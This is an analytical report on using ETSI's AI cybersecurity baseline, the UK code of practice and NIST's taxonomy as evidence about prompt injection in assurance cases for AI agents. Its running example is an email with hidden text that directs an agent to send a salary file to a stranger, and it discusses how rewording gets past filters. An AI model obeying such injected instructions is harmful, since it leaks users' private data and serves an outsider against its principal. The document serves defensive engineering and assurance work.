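# AI cybersecurity baselines as evidence about prompt injection in assurance cases for AI agents

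## Prompt injection, assurance cases and what conformity means

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The attacker writes text that the model reads and follows as though it were a legitimate instruction. The term dates from 2022, when most such software only answered questions. Developers have since let models take actions by giving them access to mailboxes, files and payment systems, so a successful injection can now move money or data.

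Several organisations have published documents on AI security that address prompt injection. ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and information technology, publishes a set of minimum requirements that became a European Standard in December 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a classification of attacks. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes ranked lists of risks, and prompt injection is first on its list for language-model applications. A developer who has followed these documents will want to cite them when a customer or regulator asks whether a product is safe. How much the citation helps depends on what the developer is claiming and what the document requires.

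### An agent that reads email

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model selects through tools. Suppose an agent has tools for reading a user's email, searching their files and sending messages. The user types "deal with this morning's mail". The software builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model responds with a call to the inbox tool. The software runs the call, adds the text of the new emails to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may then select a file search, and after that a reply. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

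Now suppose one of the emails comes from a stranger. It contains a polite enquiry and, below that, in white type on a white background, an instruction to find the latest salary file and send it to a certain address. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it next outputs a file search and an outgoing message. The software carries out both, and the user still gets a summary of the morning's mail.

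That is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in material the agent reads. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text, as when an employee tries to talk the agent into opening a folder that the developer's instructions put off limits. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the indirect form: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that ends up directing the agent without the authority to do so. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) specifies that the attacker cannot edit the developer's prompt or the user's. The attacker instead plants text in emails, web pages, shared documents or comments on a code repository. An attacker can therefore reach the email agent through shared documents as well as email, because the agent's file search can return a document that an outsider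 has edited.

*AgentSys* (2026) gives three reasons why indirect prompt injection can do more damage than the direct form. An innocent user triggers it by asking the agent to fetch something. The agent's tools let the attack do harm well beyond producing bad text. One attacker can also plant instructions in many pages or documents, and so reach many agents without contacting them.

The attack works because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as a single sequence of word fragments, all processed by the same layers. SQL injection is a similar-looking problem in databases, where an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set in advance what counts as a command, so the database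 never executes anything a visitor types. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that models offer no place for such a fix, since a model handles neither commands nor data, only a next token to predict. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST classification, likewise traces indirect injection to a combined channel for data and instructions. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the email as data or training the model to rank the developer's words above it, but neither step separates instructions from data inside the model. David C thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, though this is an expert's judgement, not a proof.

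### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The form comes from safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a two-page summary of one current method, lists the parts of an assurance case as claims, argument and evidence, and the defeaters that challenge them.

A claim has to be precise enough to be false. "The agent is secure" fails that test; "no email from outside the company can cause the agent to send a user's files outside the company" passes it. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Here there might be three:

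- The send tool is the only route by which text can leave the company.
- A check written in ordinary code, outside the model, examines every message before it goes.
- Once the agent has opened a file, the check refuses any message to an outside address.

Evidence sits underneath: a code review, a test log, a record of how the company configured the mail server.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what it means. "The agent ignored all 500 of our test injections" is a measured claim. "Attackers rarely succeed against the agent" is the useful claim the developer would like to infer from it. That inference needs its own justification, in this case that the 500 tests resemble what attackers will send, and with prompt injection the inference is usually the weak step.

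A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Suppose a reviewer objects to the first of the three smaller claims because the window that displays the agent's summary loads pictures from web addresses, and stolen text can be sent out as part of an address. (Vassilev and colleagues mention image loading as a possible leak.) *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats the claim as unsupported until someone investigates the objection, along with everything that rests on the claim, up to the top of the case. If the investigation confirms the objection, the developer has to change the argument and possibly the product, for instance by blocking remote pictures, or else openly accept the flaw as a residual risk and show that it is small. If the window never loads remote pictures, the objection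 fails, but it can stay on file for the next reviewer who has the same worry. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and they want developers to look for defeaters to guard against confirmation bias.

Safety engineers have traditionally worked on accidents and left attackers to a separate discipline, but that division is hard to defend. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the UK's protective security authority, NPSA, calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud write in *Security-Informed Safety* that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Suppose the email agent handled 100,000 ordinary emails and sent a file to the wrong person twice. That is a respectable accident rate, but it doesn't measure how the agent would handle an email written to cause that error. An attacker can search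 for a rare input that makes the system fail and then send it repeatedly. A safety argument that leaves out injection therefore has an obvious defeater, however good its accident figures. Guidance on combining safety and security arguments is recent. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a working group of safety and security engineers, offers a framework for a joint case and notes how little guidance there was before on structuring one.

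### What a developer can conform to, and who checks

Conformity means fulfilling a document's requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, doesn't define conformity, but it defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation. So the first thing to check in any document is whether it states requirements.

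A developer can conform to a baseline, which is a published set of minimum security requirements. The ETSI document is a baseline. Its numbered provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an assessor can record whether the developer has met each one. A taxonomy such as NIST's classifies attacks. Vassilev and colleagues offer theirs as a common language for other standards to draw on, but a developer's claim that a product "conforms to the NIST taxonomy" can't be tested, because the taxonomy sets no requirements. A risk list such as OWASP's ranks concerns, which helps a developer decide where to start, but it doesn't define when the developer has done enough. A contract can base requirements on such a list. If a bank requires its supplier to document a countermeasure for every item on the OWASP list, the supplier can meet or fail that requirement, but it would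 be conforming to the contract rather than to the list.

It also matters who vouches for the result. ISO/IEC distinguish three cases:

- The developer of the email agent checks its own product and issues a declaration. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as the developer.
- A customer, say the bank, sends its own people to check. The standard has no special name for the statement they produce.
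- A body independent of both checks the product and issues a certificate.

According to the NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), buyers generally rely on a supplier's declaration where a failure to conform would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. A certificate may deserve more confidence, because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure.

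Using an independent assessor doesn't add requirements to a standard, though. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, even a scrupulous laboratory can certify the pot, and the buyer still has no assurance that it is safe. Assurance also depends on what is being certified. Certification of a management system covers how a company runs itself, and the assessor may never see the email agent in operation.

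Product requirements can be performance standards or design standards, and the same primer illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for whether it does, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter. A baseline for AI agents could in principle take either form. It could require a filter on incoming email, or it could set a maximum attack success rate and prescribe a test. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

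Many standards for critical software regulate the developer's working methods. They call for process evidence, which concerns how an organisation built and managed a system, such as training records, audit logs and threat models (written analyses of who might attack and how). Product evidence concerns the system itself, such as test results or a proof about its design. *On Software Certification* calls it strange that a regulator tests a baby walker against a standard for baby walkers, yet judges a pacemaker by generic standards for the process of writing software.

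Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to one failure in a billion flying hours, and they cite an estimate that demonstrating this rate would take 114,155 years of testing. Since nobody can run that test, the standards require rigorous development instead. Habli and colleagues object that good methods do not necessarily produce the required failure rate, and that the standards lack an argument linking the quality of the process to the behaviour of the product. They do not dismiss process evidence, because a rigorous process gives grounds for trusting what it produces, including test results. For the email agent, records of how the testers worked make a result of 500 out of 500 more credible. Without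 a test result, the customer could have the same records and still not know how often the agent follows injected instructions.

### Four claims about prompt injection

A developer can mean four quite different things by saying that it has dealt with prompt injection.

| Claim | What it asserts | Sample sentence for the email agent | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The organisation has identified prompt injection and manages the risk | "Our threat model covers injected emails, a named manager owns the risk, and we review it before every release." | The threat model, the risk register, minutes of the reviews |
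| Safeguard | Named safeguards are present and work as specified | "A filter scans every email and attachment before the model reads it, and flags at least 95% of the injections in our reference set." | Inspection of the running system; a test of the filter on the reference set |
| Resistance | A defined attacker succeeds in injecting the agent no more often than a stated rate | "An outsider who can email the user, and who knows our defences, succeeds in at most 1% of attempts." | Attacks on the whole agent by testers who have the same knowledge and access |
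| Containment | An injection that succeeds cannot cause a stated harm | "Even if the agent follows a stranger's email, it cannot send the user's files outside the company." | A design analysis of every route out; tests in which the testers dictate the model's output |

An auditor can settle the management claim from process evidence, without running the agent. The other three claims need product evidence, and the resistance claim needs the most demanding kind, which is adaptive testing. The tester knows the defence and adjusts the attacks to it, because the attacker in the sample sentence would do the same. This testing also takes many attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of attack tried.

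Each claim can be true while the next one in the table is false. Suppose the developer holds its reviews, keeps its threat model current and has a manager who takes the job seriously. A routine update then changes the format in which attachments reach the filter, and the filter lets them through without scanning them. The management claim is still true, but the safeguard claim is now false and will stay false at least until somebody tests the filter again.

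The developer repairs it, and the filter once more flags 95% of the reference set. But an attacker has no reason to pick from the reference set. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adds that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events, so a detector trained to find the first may not indicate the second. Some of the emails that the filter misses would have had no effect on the model, while an attacker who keeps rewording may find one that gets past the filter and works every time. So if a filter misses 5% of its reference set, the attack success rate could still be far below or far above 5%.

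Suppose the developer retrains the model, and adaptive testing now supports an attack success rate of 1%. If an attacker sends one email to each of 500 users, on average five agents will follow the email's instructions, which is consistent with the resistance claim. If nothing outside the model restricts the send tool, those five users' files will leave the company.

Developers can contain prompt injection even before models can resist it. David C passes on a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger may not search the user's files or send messages in the user's name, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email may not do so either. Ordinary code can enforce the rule, and an engineer can inspect that code. Under such a rule, the agent could follow every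 injected email it received without leaking any files. The rule also blocks actions the user may want, such as answering a new supplier's email with the contract attached, which the user would then have to do by hand. It protects only against the harm named in the claim. An agent that cannot send files to anyone can still follow a hidden instruction to leave the bank's fraud warning out of the morning summary.

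## The ETSI baseline and the UK code of practice

A developer who wants requirements to conform to can start with ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European Standard EN 304 223. It is based on a code of practice that the UK government published eleven months earlier.

### From a UK code to a European Standard

The UK government issued its voluntary code on AI cyber security in January 2025, after an international consultation the year before. The code was to be the basis for a global standard at ETSI, according to the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the guide for the UK's technology ministry. Officials from the ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each draft.

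ETSI's committee on securing AI did the work. ETSI describes the committee as a mix of international organisations, government bodies and security experts. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same title as the current standard. The text then went through the approval procedure for European Standards, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's body, EVS, adopted it with effect from 31 December 2025. The EVS catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard. Developers can ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

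The provisions have the same wording in both ETSI versions, but the status of the documents they cite changed. The April 2025 specification listed 21 outside documents, including the NIST taxonomy and an OWASP guide, as necessary for applying it. The European Standard lists the same material as further reading that is "not required for conformance". An auditor working under the specification had some basis for asking whether a developer had used the NIST or OWASP material on prompt injection, but one working under the standard has only the provisions.

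In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a news service for the UK public sector, carried a notice that the government would "soon" update the UK code to match the European Standard. A developer who cites the code should therefore give the date of the edition.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

ETSI groups the requirements under 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. The design principles cover staff awareness, secure design, threat and risk management, and human responsibility. The development principles cover assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. The one deployment principle covers what to tell users, the two maintenance principles cover updates and monitoring, and the last principle covers disposal. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should" and four use both.

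| Phase | Principles | Provisions | "Shall" only | Both | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 45 | 4 | 23 |

The share of provisions that are requirements varies widely by principle. The principles on staff awareness and the supply chain contain 11 provisions, ten of which are pure requirements. Those on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain 15, of which only four are requirements. These three principles are the most likely to produce evidence of how the system behaves, so a developer can meet every "shall" in the document and still lack much of the evidence that an assurance case about prompt injection would need.

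The provisions also divide the work between roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a System Operator deploys it. In the running example, the company that built the email agent is the Developer, the bank that bought it is the System Operator, and the bank's employees are the End-users. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company is a Developer too.

### Where prompt injection appears in the text

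The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction's list of risks that set AI apart from other software, and not in any provision. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks specific to AI. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, and the other two extract information about that data. A threat model could cover all three without considering malicious instructions in an email that an agent reads. The notice on Wired-Gov lists indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard tackles, but someone reading only the provisions would not conclude that.

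Prompt injection falls under the provisions because it fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, an "attempt to manipulate an AI model by introducing specially crafted inputs" so that the model produces errors or unintended outcomes. White text on a white background in an email is a specially crafted input, and a salary file sent to a stranger is an unintended outcome. The definition also covers direct injection, since it doesn't specify who supplies the input. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure.

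So a developer can't claim conformity and also maintain that prompt injection is outside the standard. How much the developer has to do about it depends on the word "withstand", which ETSI doesn't define. The provision also specifies no attacker, test or threshold. ETSI can't have meant that no attack ever succeeds, because it acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. On David C's view of language models, no agent built on one could conform under that reading. But "withstand" presumably requires more than designing with attacks in mind and doing something about them, since almost any developer could show that.

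Suppose three developers build the same email agent. The first installs a filter that catches 95% of a reference set of injections. The second leaves emails unfiltered but uses ordinary code to block the agent from sending files whenever it has read a stranger's message. The third adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore commands in emails, then tests it with ten injections, none of which work. Each developer can give an auditor a design document that identifies the attack and describes a measure against it. The auditor may well think the third developer's measure is weak, but would struggle to show that it violates the wording of 5.1.2-2.

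A provision that turned the sample resistance claim into a requirement, with its 1% limit and independent testers to check it, would be a performance standard that an auditor could test. Provision 5.1.2-2 states the performance ETSI wants but leaves the measurement to others.

ETSI's technical report TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), narrows the gap a little. It was written for the April specification, keeps the four scenarios of Sotiropoulos's guide and gives example measures for each provision. For 5.1.2-2, it advises developers to model the threats, choose standard controls, document each control and attach test cases that verify whether it works, all of which an auditor can check. In the chatbot scenario, the suggested control is input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". Input validation works well for data with a fixed format, such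 as a date or an account number, but validating free text, such as an email, tends to become the search for bad phrases that David C warns against. A developer who follows the advice can support a safeguard claim about the validator, but not yet a claim about how often attackers get past it.

It is also doubtful that Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers to filter email that arrives after the model is designed. The provision obliges them to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", and ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. But the duty applies "when designing the model" and again when the developer revises it, so on the plain wording it covers the data that goes into making a model.

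### The provisions that bear on the email agent

The table below lists 5.1.2-2 and the other provisions that matter most for prompt injection. The last column gives the strongest claim the record could support if the work behind it was thorough. A record that barely satisfies the provision will often support less.

| Provision | Force | Record for the email agent | Strongest claim it can support |
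|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Shall | Design document listing the safeguards, with a test for each | Safeguard |
| 5.1.2-6: only the permissions that the function requires | Shall | List of tools and permissions, with a risk assessment | Containment, for harms that need a permission the agent lacks |
| 5.1.3-1: analyse threats and manage risks | Shall; contents of the threat model, should | Threat model that includes injected emails | Management |
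| 5.1.3-1.3: choose controls by cost and risk tolerance | Shall | The bank's risk register, with the risks it accepts | Management |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | Shall; details, should | Developer's notice to the bank; bank's notice to its staff | Management |
| 5.1.3-4: monitor and review; some risk remains | Should | Notes of periodic reviews | Management |
| 5.1.4-3: technical measures for human oversight | Shall, where oversight is a risk control | Design and test records for the approval screen | Safeguard |
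| 5.2.5-1: security testing before release | Shall | Developer's test report | Resistance, if the testing was adaptive and the report gives a rate |
| 5.2.5-2: operator's testing before deployment | Shall | The bank's test report | Resistance, on the same conditions, for the bank's own set-up |
| 5.2.5-2.1: independent testers | Should | Outside testers' report | Resistance, on the same conditions |
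| 5.2.5-3: share findings with operators | Should | Developer's report in the bank's files | The claim that the report itself supports |
| 5.2.5-4: outputs don't allow reverse engineering | Should | Tests for leaks of instructions or training data | Resistance, only for users who try to extract them |
| 5.2.5-4.1: outputs don't give unintended influence | Should | Tests in which users try to steer the agent | Resistance, for direct injection only |
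| 5.4.1-2: retest after major updates | Should | New test report for each major version | Resistance, for the new version |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Shall | Log of emails read and tool calls made | Safeguard, if the log shows the filter running on each email |
| 5.4.2-2: analyse the logs | Should | Alerts and analysts' notes | Management |

### Permissions

Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to the containment claim. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, the provision allows only the permissions that the system's function requires, and these need a risk assessment. An agent that only summarises mail does not need a send tool, so a developer who leaves one in has failed a requirement. An inspector can check this in the configuration without relying on anyone's account of it.

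The agent in the example, however, is supposed to read mail, search files and send replies. It needs all three permissions to do this, so the developer may grant them, and together they are enough to leak the salary file. The provision limits permissions to what the agent's job requires, but the containment claim concerns what an attacker who controls the model could do with them. Under the rule that David C passes on, the agent's permissions would drop once it had read a stranger's email. Provision 5.1.2-6 doesn't require that, so a fixed list of permissions satisfies it.

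The guide's advice goes further than the provision. ETSI warns that an attacker can coerce an AI system's actions, and wants the risk assessment to cover every possible state of the model, including those the designers never intended. For a chatbot that controls other software, such as a booking system, the guide says the developer should work out what would happen if the chatbot used its integrations in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. The developer should also consider giving a security specialist the full list of integrations and permissions and asking what harm the specialist could do with them.

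That second exercise amounts to a containment analysis, because it assumes that the attacker already has the tools. A specialist who gets the email agent's list would need about a minute to see that an attacker could search for the salary file, attach it and send it. The developer might then block files to outside addresses, make the user approve each message, or write the risk down and ship the agent unchanged. Nothing in 5.1.2-6 rules out the last option, because the permissions are still the ones the job requires and somebody has assessed the risk.

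### Threats, costs and the risk that remains

Under the risk management provisions, an organisation could ship that agent and still conform. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires the organisation to analyse threats and manage risks, and 5.1.3-1.3 requires the System Operator to apply controls based on several considerations, including their cost and the organisation's risk tolerance. This is ordinary practice in security, where nobody can afford every control. For an assurance case, though, it means that conformity depends on the bank's own risk tolerance, which may differ from that of the employee whose salary is in the file.

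The guide's example of such a weighing is a chatbot for which indirect prompt injection is rated high risk in recruitment and low risk in summarising internal documents. ETSI doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that applicants write their own CVs and have a motive to cheat, while colleagues write the internal documents. If so, the low rating depends on colleagues having written all the documents, and shared folders can also hold text from outsiders, such as a supplier's proposal. The email agent reads strangers' messages all day, so by the same reasoning its risk is high.

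Under provision 5.1.3-2, a Developer that cannot resolve a threat has to tell the System Operator, who has to tell the End-users. ETSI's example is indirect prompt injection. An app that summarises documents may be vulnerable to it, and the developer should make sure that operators know, so that they can add checks on incoming PDFs. If David C is right that the risk will always remain, every developer of an agent that reads outside text has an unresolved threat to report. A developer who conforms to 5.1.3-2 will therefore have stated in writing that prompt injection isn't solved in its product, and the bank can cite that notice against any sales brochure that claims otherwise. In an assurance case, the notice is a defeater for any claim that the agent is immune, but it is compatible with a claim that attackers succeed in at most 1% of attempts.

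The guide illustrates the monitoring that 5.1.3-4 recommends with an organisation that learns of a new kind of injection from threat reports. The injection uses emoticons to get past safety measures, and the organisation builds its own guardrails to detect and block it. Minutes of that decision are good evidence for the management claim, but they don't show how the agent would fare against the next technique, because the guardrails were built for one that attackers were already using.

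### Human approval

A developer might prefer to have the user approve every message before the agent sends it. Provision 5.1.4-3 applies when an organisation relies on human oversight as a risk control, and requires it to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. The guide gives a related example with two kinds of control. A chatbot that books appointments or orders office supplies has a low to moderate impact, so it gets an override that lets a person cancel afterwards. An operator has to approve each customer offer with high legal and reputational risks in advance. The email agent also needs approval in advance, because an email can't be recalled from a stranger's inbox.

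If ordinary code holds every message until the user clicks, a test can show that nothing is sent without a click, which supports a safeguard claim. A containment claim would also need evidence that users notice when something is wrong, and a person who approves forty harmless replies each morning may approve the forty-first without reading it. ETSI's guide recommends designing interfaces that don't condition people to click "approve" and regularly measuring how accurate their decisions are. A developer could get the missing evidence by planting fake injections and recording how many of them users catch. But this advice falls under provisions 5.1.4-1 and 5.1.4-2, which are recommendations rather than requirements.

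ETSI's guide proposes showing reviewers a summary of a triage chatbot's reasoning, but this could backfire for an agent. If the model that read the hostile email also writes the summary, the attacker's text can influence both the summary and the outgoing message, and the user may see a reassuring explanation beside a message with the salary file attached. Ordinary code should fill in the recipient and the attachment names, so that the user sees at least some information that the attacker hasn't altered.

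### Testing, updates and logs

The testing provisions come closest to the resistance claim. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires Developers to ensure that everything they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process", and 5.2.5-2 requires System Operators to test before deployment. Neither provision requires a particular test result. If the developer's testers got the email agent to leak a file in 40 of 100 attempts, the developer would still have met 5.2.5-1. An auditor could object that such an agent isn't designed to withstand attacks, but that objection falls under 5.1.2-2 and raises the same difficulty over "withstand".

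The four remaining provisions in this group are recommendations. Under 5.2.5-4.1, the one closest to prompt injection, developers should evaluate outputs to make sure they do not provide "System Operators or End-users with unintended influence over the system". This covers an employee who persuades the agent to open a forbidden folder, but not a stranger who emails it instructions, because the stranger is neither an operator nor an end-user. A developer can therefore follow the recommendation fully while testing only direct injection.

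The guide fills this gap with recommendations on testing. Under 5.2.5-1, it advises the chatbot's developer to test for indirect injection through PDF uploads, a risk identified in the example's threat model, and to include the same attack in the annual penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Under 5.2.5-2, it recommends automated tests during development to check resilience against common attack patterns from OWASP's list, and under 5.2.5-2.1, accredited outside testers.

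This testing programme would be respectable for many products, but it lacks some essentials for a resistance claim. The guide contains no suggested number of attempts or acceptable success rate, and no recommendation that testers know the agent's defences and adapt to them. The automated tests are especially easy to misread. They usefully catch new versions that have become worse at handling known attacks, but an agent can resist the same 200 injections at every build and still be vulnerable to a reworded one. The scope of testing also depends on the threat model. If that model omits injected emails, the tests may omit them too, and both records will look complete.

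In the earlier example, a routine change disabled the attachment filter. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling to address the risks that arise when somebody changes a setting. But provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends repeating the security tests, and only for major updates, which developers should treat like new models. Repeating the tests would have shown that the filter no longer scanned attachments. Two other requirements can make retesting compulsory. Under 5.2.3-3, developers have to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, which should catch a change of the underlying model. A strict auditor could also treat each update as a release under 5.2.5-1. In any case, a developer who says that the agent "was tested" should name the version.

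Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions. ETSI doesn't list what an agent's log should contain. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. For the email agent, these failed calls might be a series of rejected attempts to send a file, each after a slightly different message from the same address.

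One confirmed leak in the logs disproves a containment claim, but a year without one supports the claim less strongly, because there may have been no attacks, or an attack may have worked and looked like ordinary mail. Provision 5.4.2-2 recommends, but does not require, analysing the logs, which could reduce the doubt about undetected attacks.

### How far the guide's scenarios cover an agent

The guide applies its advice to four scenarios. In the first, an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's language model, for instance to answer shoppers' questions or schedule hospital appointments. In the second, a software company trains a fraud detector on transaction data. In the third, a technology company sells access to a large model that handles text, audio and images. In the fourth, a small organisation develops an openly available model for specific uses, such as legal work.

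None of these is an agent in the sense used here, although ETSI defines "agentic systems" in the guide and discusses them under 5.1.2-6. The fraud detector is irrelevant to prompt injection because it classifies transactions and doesn't follow instructions. The chatbot is the closest to an agent, since in some examples it reads PDFs that may contain injected instructions, and in others it books appointments or orders supplies. The large-model scenario includes connections to calendars and email services. ETSI advises the provider to test how such features work together, for example whether someone could use them to reach confidential data or send misleading emails.

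One example does connect an injection to a tool. It appears under 5.3.1-2.2, a provision about informing users of security updates. The operator of a hiring chatbot switches off its emailing function after a prompt injection attack abuses it, and the guide advises telling users why. Switching the tool off is a sound response that contains the harm. But the guide doesn't work through the earlier question of how to design a system that reads strangers' text, has access to private files and can send messages, all in one task. A developer of the email agent has to piece together an answer from separate advice on PDFs and permissions.

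The guide also can't settle disputes about conformity. ETSI presents the examples as non-exhaustive and allows other ways of meeting the provisions, so ignoring an example doesn't in itself mean failing a requirement. A separate specification, TS 104 216, covers conformity checks, which are outside the guide's scope, as they were outside Sotiropoulos's. Yet under 5.1.2-7 the guide advises the chatbot's developer to ask suppliers for evidence that they comply with the baseline. Unless the developer asks for particular records, a supplier could answer with little more than a declaration.

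### What the NCSC's post adds

David C's post for the NCSC appeared on 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted the European Standard. He argues that nobody may ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for a language model. The baseline doesn't contain this test. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires organisations to assess needs, risks and mitigations when deciding whether to create an AI system, and the guide suggests that a simpler algorithm may be better for some jobs, but the provision sets no criterion for the decision.

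He recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume the trick will sometimes work and ask what the attacker gains. If the model can call a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. He therefore puts more weight on safeguards in ordinary code that limit the system's actions than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He also tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

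David C presents his steps as "aligned to" TS 104 223. He begins with awareness among developers, moves on to secure design and ends with monitoring, each of which has its own principle in the baseline. He doesn't cite individual provisions, and his most useful advice goes beyond them. No provision requires developers to set limits in ordinary code or to reduce the agent's privileges after it reads a stranger's text. A developer who follows the post will probably satisfy the matching provisions, but a developer can satisfy them without following the post. The third developer in the earlier example, with one added sentence and ten failed injections, could produce a record for each provision without having taken the post's main advice.

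He considers the problem urgent because of the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had defences. Safer defaults came after a decade of breaches. He fears that language models will follow the same course as companies build them into most applications. If they do, even a baseline with modest requirements could help, because many of the SQL injection breaches hit sites that had done nothing to prevent them.

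### The case for the baseline

ETSI calls the document a baseline, so it is fair to judge it as a minimum. Its 72 provisions have to apply to a fraud detector, a hospital chatbot and a company that trains large models. A maximum success rate for injected emails would be irrelevant to the fraud detector, and a rate that suits a tool for summarising press releases would be dangerously high for one that makes payments. A fixed set of test attacks would quickly become outdated, and developers would tune their products to it. On this view, the developer should state the rate in its own claim, and the bank can then decide whether 1% is good enough for an agent with access to salary files. More specific guidance may also come, since arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, an entry on a website about software quality, lists a companion ETSI report on generative AI, TR 104 159, as forthcoming.

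The baseline also has practical effects. Applying the provision on permissions can remove a send tool from an agent that doesn't need it, after which no email, however worded, can make the agent send anything through that tool. The two testing requirements oblige the developer and the bank each to examine the system before people depend on it. Even the provisions that yield only management evidence are useful. Because of 5.1.3-2, for example, the bank should learn about unresolved injection risks from its supplier before an attacker exploits them. Following the baseline also produces the inventory, threat model and list of permissions that anyone writing an assurance case would need.

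These are good reasons for a developer to adopt the baseline and for a bank to ask for it. They don't make conformity stronger evidence that attackers rarely succeed against the agent. An agent can conform without this being true, because 5.1.2-2 can be read permissively and the test has no pass mark. A developer can cite conformity for the management claim with little argument, provided that the threat model includes injected emails. To support a stronger claim, the developer has to cite the particular record. If the bank gets only a declaration of conformity, it should ask for the list of permissions and the full test report, including the attacks that worked.

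## The NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

A developer who follows the ETSI baseline decides which threats to model and can overlook some. Comparing those threats with someone else's list of attacks can reveal the omissions. NIST's report AI 100-2 E2025, released in March 2025, contains such a list, with an index that gives each class of attack an identifier. Vassilev and colleagues compiled the list from the research literature, conversations with experts and their own work.

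### Five properties of an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five properties. The table shows how these apply to the email in which a stranger tells the agent to send out the salary file.

| Property | Values for a generative system | The salary-file attack |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative | Generative |
| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
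| Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Privacy |
| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, of the model or of a resource the model reads; ability to query the model | Control of a resource, namely the email |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (grey-box), little or none (black-box) | Unknown, so the developer has to assume a level |

A predictive system classifies or scores its input, as a fraud detector does with transactions, while a generative system produces text, images or other content. Availability attacks keep users from getting timely service. Integrity attacks make the system produce what the attacker wants, and privacy attacks extract restricted information. Misuse means getting around the system owner's restrictions, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions from a chatbot.

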